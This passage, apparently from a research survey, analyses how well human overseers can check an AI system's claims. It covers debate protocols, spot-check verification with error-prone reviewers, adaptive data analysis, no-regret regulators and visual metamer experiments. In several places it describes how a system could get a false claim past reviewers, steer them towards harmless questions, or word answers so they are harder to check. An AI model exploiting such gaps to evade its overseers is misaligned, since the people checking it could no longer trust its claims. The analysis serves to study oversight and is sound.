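In their example, a claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob's chance might have been only 1 in 50. To rule out such arguments, the protocol makes Alice lose if her case is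 too sensitive to small errors.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. It is the smallest total of non-negative weights on the sub-claims such that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Bob uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a set whose reversal changes it, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. He and Alice then repeat the procedure on the sub-claim he picked, and after d levels a person judges the one small claim that remains. If the top claim is false, the claim the person judges is false with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

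With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times catches a false claim with 95% probability and takes 191 human judgements, whereas splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims over three levels produces 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because they also prove that nobody can do much better on the same argument. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the bottom questions are all different, Bob and the judge together must ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ of them (58 here) to be right 95% of the time. The protocol is no better than a spot check on an argument whose every step is essential, such as a proof, because ρ then equals the number of steps.

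The lower bound depends on treating the human as a *black box* that answers any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. Li and colleagues think it implausible that reading the "code" of human judgement could get around this, though they leave open whether some weaker relaxation would help. Their model also fixes a yes-or-no answer to every question in advance and counts that answer as the truth, so all 191 judgements are correct by definition.

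### A checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues model the person as a *verifier*, who checks a claim made by an AI system and sometimes makes mistakes in doing so. Their example is a conference organiser who reviews a schedule that the system says has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists all J requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

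The guarantee now uses two numbers for each round. The first, q, is the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, which is 1 − 1/J for the schedule. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly, whatever has happened so far and whatever the system has just answered. The person no longer has to resemble any circuit or tree, and it doesn't matter which other faults they might notice.

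A false claim fails a round if the check would expose it and the person does the check properly. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the chance of passing is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

which treats every botched check as a pass. The organiser keeps a running *evidence value* that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20. If the permitted rounds run out first, the organiser rejects.

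To see why this works, suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is currently M. The next value is M/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise 0, so its expected value is at most M. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, whatever has happened so far, is a *supermartingale*. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has on average at most 1 at the end, so they reach 20 with probability at most 1/20. By the same reasoning, known as Ville's inequality, the evidence value for a false claim ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This holds even if the rounds are not independent and the system adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked.

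The system can also steer a curious reviewer towards harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow leads from the conversation in some rounds, provided that each round's question has a fixed chance λ of being drawn at random and the system cannot tell which kind of question it is answering. The chance of exposing a false claim then falls to λ/J per correctly executed round, because only the random questions count towards it.

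A true claim must pass the same checks. Let a be the least chance that an honest system gives an adequate answer. Then a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, if the bounds are the same for every check. This time the calculation treats every botched check as a failure. More checks therefore lower both the chance of accepting a false claim and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one. The tolerance for accepting false claims sets a minimum number of checks, the tolerance for rejecting true claims sets a maximum, and there may be no number that satisfies both.

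### Effort and fatigue

Longer reviews also tire people, so c should fall as n grows. Zhang and colleagues model c as the product of two terms. One rises with the effort and expertise a person brings to a check, and the other shrinks exponentially with the check's *cognitive load*, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind. A reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, so splitting a review into more checks leaves less for each. In one example with q = 0.2, a reviewer with 20 units of effort can meet both targets with two to four checks. Increasing the effort to 180 units raises the maximum to ten checks but leaves the minimum at two.

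Cognitive load is a better unit than the bit for the surgeon's note because it counts the context. It also lets us ask when several small checks are better than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying a claimed product C of two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, with arithmetic modulo 101. The large check multiplies the matrices in full and compares the result with C. The small check, due to Freivalds, uses a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry. With the rest of t fixed, changing the entry of t that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes one coordinate of the difference between A(Bt) and Ct, so at most one of the two settings makes that coordinate zero. Each small check therefore detects a wrong product with probability at least 1/2.

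The person should accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. The large check would be infallible if executed correctly, but in the model the person has only a 93.8% chance of doing so. The bound on accepting a false claim is then 6.2%, which misses the target. Five small checks with the same total effort lower that bound to 3.3%, and a true claim passes all of them with probability at least 91.1%. Four checks would miss the target for false claims, and six would miss the target for true ones.

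These results follow from loads that Zhang and colleagues assumed, 0.20 for the large check and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small one. If the large check's load were 0.10, it would also meet both targets. No people took part, so the example shows only that splitting a review can help. In separate simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the reviewer. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers without revision and 101 of 151 right ones. On a harder set, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers and 24 of 96 right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign of correctness. The model ran no prescribed checks and used no evidence threshold, so the theorems don't apply to it.

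### A list of fifty requirements

Spot checks on a long list show how badly the two bounds can conflict. Take J = 50, c = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that the system always answers adequately. Then q = 0.98 and q̄ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.981. Each pass multiplies the evidence value by only about 1.019, and it takes 157 passes to reach 20. The guaranteed chance that a true claim survives them is 0.95¹⁵⁷, or about 0.0003. Other values of c give:

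| Chance of executing a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 149 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 157 | 0.0003 |
| 0.90 | 165 | 0.00000003 |

The number of passes hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the length of the list. The reviewer's reliability determines whether true claims are accepted, and for them to have an 80% chance, the reviewer can make no more than about one mistake in 670 checks. Zhang and colleagues report a worse case, a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and c = 0.9. It needs 332 passes if every round is a random draw and 1,663 if only a fifth are, but their organiser has time for only 20.

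Drawing requirements at random is part of the problem. Checking each of the 50 requirements once would miss a single failure with probability at most 0.05, which meets the same target with a third of the work. But a true claim would still be guaranteed only a 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, chance of being accepted.

Changing the rule that one failed check ends the review helps more. Suppose a colleague repeats every failed check, and the organiser rejects only if both find a failure. If their mistakes are independent, a true claim now fails a round with probability at most 0.05² = 0.0025, and a real failure, once drawn, leads to rejection with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The number of passes needed rises to 165, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives rises from 0.0003 to 0.66. These gains depend on the mistakes being independent. If both people make a stable error, misreading the same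 kind of entry in the same way, the second check would not help.

The single number c also doesn't distinguish missing a failure from reporting one that isn't there. Psychologists have studied misses in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when they are rare, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to drifting attention, based on a study with 60 participants.

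Spot checks create these conditions. If one requirement in 50 fails, the organiser draws it 2% of the time and otherwise sees nothing wrong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives prevalence rates well below 1% for cancer screening and baggage checks. Comparing two times in a schedule is easier than searching an X-ray, so the miss rate from those searches may not apply here. But c has to hold for the specific requirement that fails, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence that it does. c must also hold even if the system words accurate answers in a way that makes them harder to check.

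If organisers missed 30% of the failures they drew, c would be at most 0.70 and the review would need 213 passes instead of 157. True claims could still fare better than the table suggests, because inattentive people mostly miss failures rather than report false ones. A true claim survives all 213 passes with probability 0.81 if the organiser wrongly reports a failure in 1 check out of 1,000, and with probability 0.12 if the rate is 1 in 100. A hospital that wanted to use this method would therefore have to measure the two error rates separately, and measure the miss rate with failures as rare as they are in practice.

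## People as learners who choose each question from earlier answers

The reviewers in the previous section know before they open a file how they will pick their questions. Most overseers also learn on the job. A physician who has read 1,000 files with their outcomes may notice that the program seems to overrate patients on a certain drug and start checking for that drug. Before reading the files, this physician was a *learner*, a procedure that takes data and returns a test.

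A guarantee that covers a learner must cover every test the learner might end up with. Suppose a physician learns about the data only through k yes-or-no answers, and always reacts to the same answers in the same way. There are 2ᵏ possible patterns of answers, so the physician can end up with at most 2ᵏ different tests, or about a million after 20 answers. These tests form a valid test class, but nobody can write it down without knowing how the physician would react to each pattern.

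If we knew the class of questions an overseer could ask, the overseer's learning from earlier answers would add no difficulty. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that when a sample is large enough to give accurate estimates for every function in a class, it doesn't matter whether someone picks a function before or after looking at the data. Learning becomes a problem when we cannot specify the class of questions.

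### Fooling a class and learning from it

A physician who learns to predict outcomes as well as the best rule in some class C need not belong to C, so assuming this level of success does not identify the physician's class. In the earlier example, a physician who reads the last bit of the string predicts better than any order-blind rule, but also catches predictors that pass every order-blind test.

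Casacuberta and colleagues nevertheless prove that building a predictor that fools C and learning as well as the best member of C are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. If a method can fool C with error of order ε² whatever the outcomes are, O(1/ε⁵) calls to it are enough to learn to within ε of the best member. Researchers already knew the converse. A learner with error of order ε can find the successful test in each round of the repeated correction described earlier, so O(1/ε²) calls to it are enough to fool C. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these bounds are 100,000 calls for learning and 100 for fooling C.

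The new direction is surprising because a single predictor that fools C may be no better than a coin toss, as the first-bit example showed. The proof combines many such predictors. If we write the bits as −1 and +1, using the first bit to predict the last gives an average squared error of 2. Using the average of the first t bits partly cancels their separate errors and reduces this to 1 + 1/t, close to the 1 − 1/n of the best order-blind rule.

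Averaging is not always enough. The majority vote of all n bits has a correlation of about 1/√n with the last bit, but no average of the other bits is correlated with it. The learner therefore also replaces some of the real outcomes it submits to the method with earlier predictions. This eventually forces the method to return a predictor that depends on the last bit.

If overseers are learners for a class, no general method of fooling the class takes much less computation than learning what its best member knows. Researchers expect this learning to be infeasible for physician-sized circuits, in which case a general method of fooling them would be infeasible too. The theorem covers only methods that work for any outcomes, so a developer could still find one predictor that happens to pass on one population.

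### Questions fixed in advance

A hospital that audits a program has a sample of n files and wants to know about the whole population. A *statistical query* asks for the population average of some function of a file that takes values between 0 and 1, such as the share of patients who smoke and survive. The natural answer is the average over the sample. By a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, this differs from the truth by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If an auditor fixes k questions in advance, the chance that any of the answers is that far off is at most k times as large. To keep it below β, it is enough to have

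n = ln(2k/β) / (2ε²)

files. For an error of 5 percentage points and β = 0.05, this gives the earlier figure of about 740 files for one question, but only 2,120 for a thousand questions and 3,500 for a million.

This calculation requires the questions to be independent of the files. An auditor who uses earlier answers to choose a later question may end up asking about the ways in which the sample differs from the population.

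### How an auditor can find a fault in a perfect program

Suppose a program gives every patient a survival probability of one half, and it is exactly right, because each patient's survival is a fair coin toss that nothing in the file predicts. Each file lists k features, such as whether the patient smokes, coded as +1 or −1. Suppose that these are independent fair coin tosses too. If we code the outcome y in the same way, the correlation between feature j and the outcome in the sample is

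cⱼ = (1/n) Σ xᵢⱼyᵢ

where the sum runs over the n files. The true correlation is zero, but cⱼ typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, and it is positive for about half of the features.

The auditor keeps the features with a positive cⱼ, of which there are about m = k/2, and adds them into a score. Dividing the sum by √m gives the score a variance of 1. Its correlation with the outcome in the sample is then √m times the average cⱼ of the features that the auditor kept. The positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n has an average of √(2/(πn)), so the false correlation is about

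√(k/2) · √(2/(πn)) = √(k/(πn)) ≈ 0.56·√(k/n)

With 250 features and 1,000 files, the correlation is 0.28. If the auditor had instead fixed 251 such scores in advance, all their correlations would have been within 0.14 of zero with 95% probability. Each feature's error is only about 0.025, but the errors add up because the auditor has selected ones that point in the same direction.

The auditor can turn the score into a test that returns yes when the sign of the score matches the outcome. On these 1,000 files, this test returns yes about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for simulated outcomes. The auditor would report an advantage of 0.11 against a program that no test can beat, and the advantage would disappear on new files.

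Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give a similar example in which the analyst keeps every feature and reverses those with a negative correlation. This produces a false correlation of about 0.80·√(k/n). In both versions, the analyst follows a natural procedure and does not intend to deceive anyone. The researchers also cite data-analysis competitions run by Kaggle, where participants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed set of test data. When the organisers score the best entries on unused data at the end, they often find that the models had fitted the peculiarities of the first set.

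The opposite mistake is also possible. If a developer adjusts a program until the auditor finds no more faults in the same 1,000 files, the program may have been fitted to those files and could still fail on other patients.

### How many questions a sample can support

In the example, only the last question depends on earlier answers, so the auditor could select features on 500 files and test the score on the other 500. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) groups questions into *rounds*, which are batches of questions that do not depend on one another's answers. The auditor's questions form two rounds. If every question depends on the one before, k questions form k rounds, and giving each round its own files requires many files when k is large.

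Adding random noise to the answers reduces the cost. The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that changing any one file barely changes the probability of any set of answers. The auditor then learns little about individual files, and so can't fit the next question to the peculiarities of the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give the following requirements, apart from constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors:

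| How the auditor chooses k questions | How the hospital answers | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Sample averages | log k / ε² |
| In r rounds | Separate files for each round, plus a shared reserve | r·log k / ε² |
| Each from earlier answers | New files for every question | k / ε² |
| Each from earlier answers | Sample averages with noise | √k / ε^(5/2) |

They also have a method in which the number of files grows only with log k, even if every question depends on earlier answers. But its running time is proportional to the number of possible files, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for files of 1,000 bits.

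Since k questions need √k files, n files support about n² questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that there is a limit not far above this. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient method can accurately answer slightly more than n³ questions from every possible analyst. Their analyst uses a *fingerprinting code*, which the computer scientists Boneh and Shaw introduced to trace leaked copies of films and software by giving each customer a slightly different version. Accurate answers similarly reveal which files they came from. The analyst can identify one file with about n² questions, and repeats the process until almost all the files are known. The analyst can then easily ask a question to which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

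Steinke and Ullman (2014) reduced the limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, using a code that can identify all the files in a single sequence of questions. If the files have about n² attributes, the same limit applies even to methods with unlimited computing power. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) therefore describes the √k requirement as essentially tight.

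Whether the hospital needs random noise depends on the analyst's computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues released limited results on this in July 2026 and have since strengthened them. Their paper *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) proves that any method without random numbers can fail after about n·log n questions from an analyst with unlimited computing power. If the analyst's computing power is realistic, such a method can still answer about n² questions, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

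The unlimited analyst lists every set of files the hospital might have and works out how the method would answer for each set. It then looks for a question to which any answer would rule out a constant fraction of the sets. With 1,000 files drawn from a population of 20,000, the list would have about 10⁴³⁰¹ entries. No auditor could do this, so the result doesn't give a hospital a reason to add random noise because of its physicians.

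### Whether people ask worst-case questions

The other hardness proofs also rely on unusual analysts. In the attacks on general efficient methods, the analyst encrypts each question so that the hospital's method can read its value only on files in the sample. The analyst can do this because they also choose the population and put the encryption keys into it. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who already knew the population would have little reason to ask about it. They show that the limit of about n² still holds when the analyst doesn't know the population, but their proof needs the stronger assumptions of public-key cryptography. They also show that any efficient attack of the known kind would need these assumptions.

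To explain how people differ from the worst case, we need to say more than that they aren't adversaries. Physicians don't encrypt their questions, but the auditor who found a fault in a perfect program wasn't an adversary either.

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models the analyst's memory as a list of numbers, h. Each answer a updates the memory to ψ(h, a), and the next question depends only on the memory. The paper considers two restrictions, one based on the tendency to favour recent information and the other on the tendency to favour first impressions.

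A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets. If two possible memories differ by some amount, and the analyst then receives the same answer in both cases, the difference shrinks by at least a factor λ < 1. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that the memory has a finite resolution Δ, so that any difference smaller than Δ disappears. An answer therefore stops affecting the questions after about

K = log(1/((1 − λ)λΔ)) / log(1/λ)

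further steps, if we set the constants that describe scale to 1. With Δ = 0.001, K is about 12 for λ = 0.5, 88 for λ = 0.9 and 1,150 for λ = 0.99. The number of files needed for t questions is of order K·log t/ε², almost as if the analyst had fixed the questions in advance. As λ approaches 1, the requirement rises to that of an unrestricted analyst who receives sample averages without noise.

A *conservative* analyst becomes less sensitive to new answers with each step. If the sensitivity at step t is ηᵗ, with η = 0.9, it falls below 0.001 after 66 steps, and later answers no longer change what the analyst asks. With noise added to the answers, the number of files needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps before this point. As η approaches 1, this becomes the √k requirement in the table.

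These bounds hold only if the person has no other way to store answers. Zrnic and Hardt show that an analyst who sees only the last few questions and answers can be as dangerous as one who sees them all, because the wording of each question can carry earlier answers forward. Without the finite resolution, an analyst whose memory fades can still preserve everything in ever smaller decimals. A physician with a notebook can simply write the answers down, so λ would have to describe the physician and the notebook together.

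Forgetting also doesn't protect against answers that arrive together. If each step supplies d answers, d times as many files are needed. An auditor who sees the correlations of 250 features on one screen can make the mistake in the example at the next step, without remembering anything beyond that step.

Zrnic and Hardt cite psychological research on both tendencies as motivation, but do not measure λ or η in people. An experimenter could estimate λ by giving two groups of auditors different early answers and the same later ones, and measuring how quickly their questions converge. But the bound requires the difference between any two memories to shrink after each new answer, whatever that answer is. Showing that auditors forget on average would not be enough, because a striking early result they never forgot would break the condition.

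### Asking only for low regret

Instead of modelling the person's memory, one can put a condition on their decisions, stated in terms of *regret*. Regret is how much better the person would have done by following some simple alternative. *External regret* compares their decisions with the best single decision repeated throughout. *Internal regret* compares them with what would have happened if the person had replaced one decision with another every time they made it, such as rejecting whenever they approved.

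In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) consider a drug company that designs clinical trials and a regulator who approves or rejects the drugs. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, while the company wants every drug approved. Suppose one drug in three is good. The company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. Half of the recommended drugs are then good, so the regulator may as well approve them, and two thirds of all drugs reach the market.

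The regulator has no regret by either measure, because no simple change would have improved the result. Yet it decides correctly only two times in three, no better than if it rejected everything without a trial. Low regret makes an overseer predictable, and in this model the company benefits from that.

Camara and colleagues want the company to do nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed trial design throughout, without assuming anything about the regulator's beliefs or the order in which drugs arrive. It isn't enough for the regulator to have low external or internal regret. A regulator with private information can leave much of it unused and still meet that standard, so it could use the information only when the company runs a particular trial design. They therefore define *counterfactual internal regret*, which also counts the loss from ignoring any information that the regulator's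 behaviour under other trial designs would reveal.

This stronger condition is harder to check because counterfactual regret depends partly on how the regulator would have responded to trials that nobody ran. External and internal regret can be calculated from a record of decisions if the quality of every drug eventually becomes known. The model assumes this even for rejected drugs, although a real regulator may never find out whether they would have worked.

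The guarantee improves slowly as well. If drugs are either good or bad and the regulator knows no more than the company, the bound on the company's regret is of order

a + (1/a)·(R + 1/(b·T^(1/4)) + √b)

where T is the number of drugs, R is the regulator's counterfactual regret, and the company chooses a and b. Even with R = 0, the best choices are about b = T^(−1/6) and a = T^(−1/24), which leave a bound of order T^(−1/24). Halving it takes about 17 million times as many drugs. This is an upper bound, so the company may learn faster, but the theorem doesn't promise that it will.

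### Calibration during a conversation

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) instead requires a person's forecasts to be calibrated at each round of a conversation with a model. Suppose a physician and a model discuss whether to operate on a tumour or wait, and the right choice depends on whether the tumour is aggressive. Take all the cases in which, at a given round, the model recommends waiting and the physician recommends operating. If the physician's forecasts of the chance that the tumour is aggressive average 70% in these cases, about 70% of the tumours should prove aggressive.

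Because this kind of calibration makes the physician's forecasts right on average in exactly these cases, operating is better than waiting by about as much as the physician expects. If the program later disagrees, and its forecasts are calibrated in the same way, switching to its recommendation improves the average result further. That average cannot improve forever, so substantial disagreement has to end. For example, suppose results are measured from 0 to 1, the forecaster expects each switch to improve the result by at least 0.1, and disagreement continues in at least 10% of cases. Each round then improves the average by at least 0.01, so there can be at most 100 such rounds, apart from calibration error.

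The physician's forecasts only have to be right on average in each group of cases, whether or not the physician is a circuit, forgets at a known rate or chooses questions in a particular way. A hospital can check this if the physician writes down a forecast at every round. With two possible recommendations from each side, there are four groups per round, so a conversation of ten rounds has 40. By the earlier calculation, checking a group's average forecast to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 patients, so checking all 40 groups takes almost 30,000. The real number would be higher, because few conversations reach the later rounds. Since the check covers only past forecasts, it can't show whether the physician's forecasts will be calibrated for later patients if the physician's standards change.

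## Experiments on whether human discrimination fits a fixed class

Computer scientists chose the models in the last three sections mainly because they could prove theorems about them. Vision scientists have spent much longer testing similar claims on people. They claim that a person's judgement can depend only on certain measurements of a light or an image, then make two lights or images that agree on all of those measurements. If people can tell the two apart, the claim is false.

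### Colour matching

Fully describing a light takes a long list of numbers, one for the power at each wavelength. In a colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a disc. One half shows a test light and the other a mixture of three fixed lights, say red, green and blue. The person adjusts the three intensities until the halves look the same. People with normal colour vision can match any test light this way, although some matches require moving one of the three lights to the other half. Lights that look the same but differ in power at some wavelengths are called *metamers*.

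Colour matches obey a few simple rules, which the mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out in 1853. If two lights match, they still match after both become brighter by the same factor, or after the same third light is added to both. Either light can also replace the other in any mixture. These rules hold if matching depends on three weighted sums. Write the power at N wavelengths as a list s, and let L be a table with N rows and three columns that gives the eye's three sensitivities to each wavelength. Then lights s and t match when

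Lᵀs = Lᵀt

Matching experiments suggested that vision reduces light to three numbers, and more than a century later physiologists identified the three types of cone cell responsible (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026, *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*).

Here the test class contains every procedure that depends on the light only through these three sums, with no limit on computation. It covers a person who stares at the disc for an hour as well as one who glances at it, because the cones lose the rest of the information and no later stage of the brain can recover it. This assumes that people use only their eyes, since a coloured filter changes the weights in L and can reveal an otherwise invisible difference. Broderick and colleagues point out that the three sums also don't predict how easily people will notice a mismatch.

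The weights differ between people. In the experiments in *Perfect appearance match between self-luminous and surface colors*, some participants accepted fewer than 10% of the matches that should have worked for a standard observer, but around 90% or more of the matches between lights with identical spectra. *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) describes the variation among people with normal colour vision using eight physiological quantities, such as the density of pigment in the lens.

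A screen can correct for one person's weights by adjusting its three colours, and *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* gives the formula. But a light that matches the original for two people must agree with it on up to six sums, and a screen with three colours generally can't satisfy six conditions. So even in this most successful case, each person has a slightly different class, and a guarantee for the standard observer doesn't cover everyone.

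### Julesz's conjecture about textures

In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed a class of tests for a more complicated judgement, whether two textures look different at a glance. The *first-order statistics* of a texture are the probabilities of each brightness at a single pixel. Its *second-order statistics* are the probabilities of each pair of brightnesses at two pixels, for every distance and direction between them. Julesz conjectured that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if their second-order statistics are the same.

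A simple texture shows why this is wrong. Toss a fair coin for every row and every column of a grid, and record each toss as +1 or −1. Make a pixel black if the product of its row's number and its column's number is +1, and white otherwise. For comparison, make a second texture by tossing a separate coin for every pixel. Small samples look like this, with # for black:

```
Row and column coins      One coin per pixel

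#..###.#...#              .#.##...#.##
.##...#.###.              ##..#.#..#..
.##...#.###.              #...#.##.#.#
#..###.#...#              ..##.#...###
.##...#.###.              .#.#..##....
#..###.#...#              #.##.#..#.#.
```

Any two pixels in the first texture lie in different rows or different columns, so at least one coin enters the product of their values only once, and that product averages zero. Each pixel also averages zero on its own, so the four possible colour pairs are equally likely, as in the second texture.

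The same is true of any three pixels. Their product contains three row coins, and since three is odd, at least one coin appears an odd number of times, which makes the average zero. The textures first differ at four pixels, because the corners of any rectangle in the first texture include an even number of black ones. A test that uses only pairs or triples of pixels has no advantage, but people see the pattern of blocks immediately.

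Julesz helped refute his own conjecture. In 1978 he, Edgar Gilbert and Jonathan Victor published textures that people can distinguish even though their third-order statistics agree. The same year, Julesz and Terry Caelli described textures that people told apart by features such as corners and closed shapes, although the textures had the same second-order statistics.

Julesz then proposed a different class. According to *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, he argued in 1981 that people glancing at a texture register only how often certain elementary shapes occur, such as elongated blobs of a particular width and orientation. He called these shapes *textons*. This claim was harder to refute than the old one because he didn't provide a way to compute textons, and without a complete list nobody can construct two textures that are sure to agree on all of them.

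The original conjecture may still be a reasonable approximation. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* finds that patches of natural images vary much more in their second-order statistics than in their third- and fourth-order ones. If vision has adapted to this variation, people should be most sensitive to second-order differences. But someone constructing images to deceive people could not rely on the approximation, because the row-and-column texture differs only in the statistics it leaves out.

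### Images matched to a model of vision

Freeman and Simoncelli revived the idea in 2011 with a much richer set of statistics. Their model measures how strongly filters for different orientations and levels of detail respond to each part of an image. It then averages these responses, and products of pairs of them, over regions that grow with distance from the centre of gaze. The *scale factor* is the width of a region divided by that distance. With a factor of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees wide. A computer makes a new image by adjusting random noise until all these averages match those of a photograph.

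Freeman and Simoncelli found that people couldn't tell two such images apart at scale factors up to about 0.5, which is also the scaling of cells in V2, an early visual area of the brain. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that the participants only compared synthetic images with each other and never saw the original photographs. Two samples of white noise are hard to tell apart, even though both are easy to distinguish from a street scene. Similarly, no test has an advantage in distinguishing two sets of outcomes drawn from the same predictor, however bad the predictor is.

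Wallis and colleagues tested whether people could tell original images from synthetic ones. Eight people, two of whom were authors, saw three images in succession and picked the one that differed, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Everyone could tell originals from synthetic images at a scale factor of 0.5. The estimated scale factor below which people could no longer tell them apart was 0.36 for photographs with large areas of grass, gravel or similar material, and 0.22 for scenes with buildings, faces or text. For the second group, people still did better than chance at 0.25, the smallest factor the researchers could produce. A single image at that factor took about 35 hours to compute.

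The difference between the two kinds of photograph is a problem for the theory because a fixed class of measurements has to work for every image. In a second experiment, four people looked for a distorted patch centred 6 degrees from their gaze. They did little better than chance when the patch was in a uniform area, even with a radius of almost 5 degrees, but readily noticed smaller distortions in areas with distinct objects. In a related study of 500 natural images, *Textures vs Non-Textures* reports that people tended to call an image a texture if a synthetic version with the same statistics looked like the original.

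Broderick and colleagues tested simpler statistics on larger images. Participants had to say which half of an image had changed between two presentations of 200 milliseconds each. One model used average brightness and the energy at each orientation and level of detail. The largest scale factor at which people couldn't tell the images apart depended heavily on what they compared:

| Images compared | Largest scale factor | Statistics, as a share of the number of pixels |
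|---|---|---|
| Original and synthetic, starting from noise | 0.065 | 34.7% |
| Two synthetic, starting from other photographs | 0.114 | 11.6% |
| Two synthetic, starting from noise | 0.252 | 2.6% |

The middle row comes from one participant, who was an author. The last column overstates how much information the model keeps, because the model's regions overlap. Even so, comparing only synthetic images would suggest that vision discards far more information than it does.

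These results support the theory better than those of Wallis and colleagues in one respect, because the limit for originals varied little between photographs. A class with small enough regions does seem to cover people who look at the centre of an image for a fifth of a second. But any such model will succeed if its regions keep shrinking, because the synthetic image must eventually become identical to the original. The success also depends on where people look. Broderick and colleagues note that the differences are easy to see for a person looking directly at the edge of the image, which anyone could do with a few more seconds.

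Viewing time matters here mostly because people can move their eyes. Using a second model of their own, Wallis and colleagues found little evidence that directing people's attention to part of an image helped while their gaze stayed fixed. They suspect that practice helps. Their participants were worse than Freeman and Simoncelli's at telling synthetic images apart, perhaps because they saw more photographs and had less chance to learn each one's typical distortions.

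### Judging whether a sequence is random

Deciding whether a coin is fair is closer to an overseer's task, because the evidence is a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. In *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum define a class of patterns that people might detect in such sequences, and rank those patterns by the kind of memory a simple abstract machine needs to recognise them. The patterns people noticed depended on how the experimenters presented the sequence, so even one person may not have a fixed class for the same data.

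People are bad at recognising randomness, but this does not by itself show that they use only weak tests. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, argue that people do badly partly because the task itself is hard. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. In 40 tosses, the strongest possible evidence for a fair coin is 20 heads, which favours it by only about 5 to 1 because a slightly biased coin often gives the same result. By contrast, 30 heads favour a biased coin by about 32 to 1. Even a perfect reasoner will often mistake a fair coin for a biased one.

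To separate this difficulty from people's misconceptions, Williams and Griffiths divided 120 students into three groups and showed each group 50 sequences of 40 coin tosses. The first group judged whether the coin was fair or biased. The second judged whether it gave heads 30% or 70% of the time, and was significantly more accurate. The third answered the same easier question as the second, but saw sequences that provided only as much evidence as the first group's, and was about as accurate as the first group. Across the 50 sequences, the share of students who chose each answer closely followed the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to it, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

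A person's failure to tell real outcomes from simulated ones therefore doesn't show that the person belongs to a weak class. Perhaps no test could have done much better with the same evidence. To show that the person belongs to a weak class, an experimenter has to compare people with the best possible test, which is feasible for coins but rarely for patient files.

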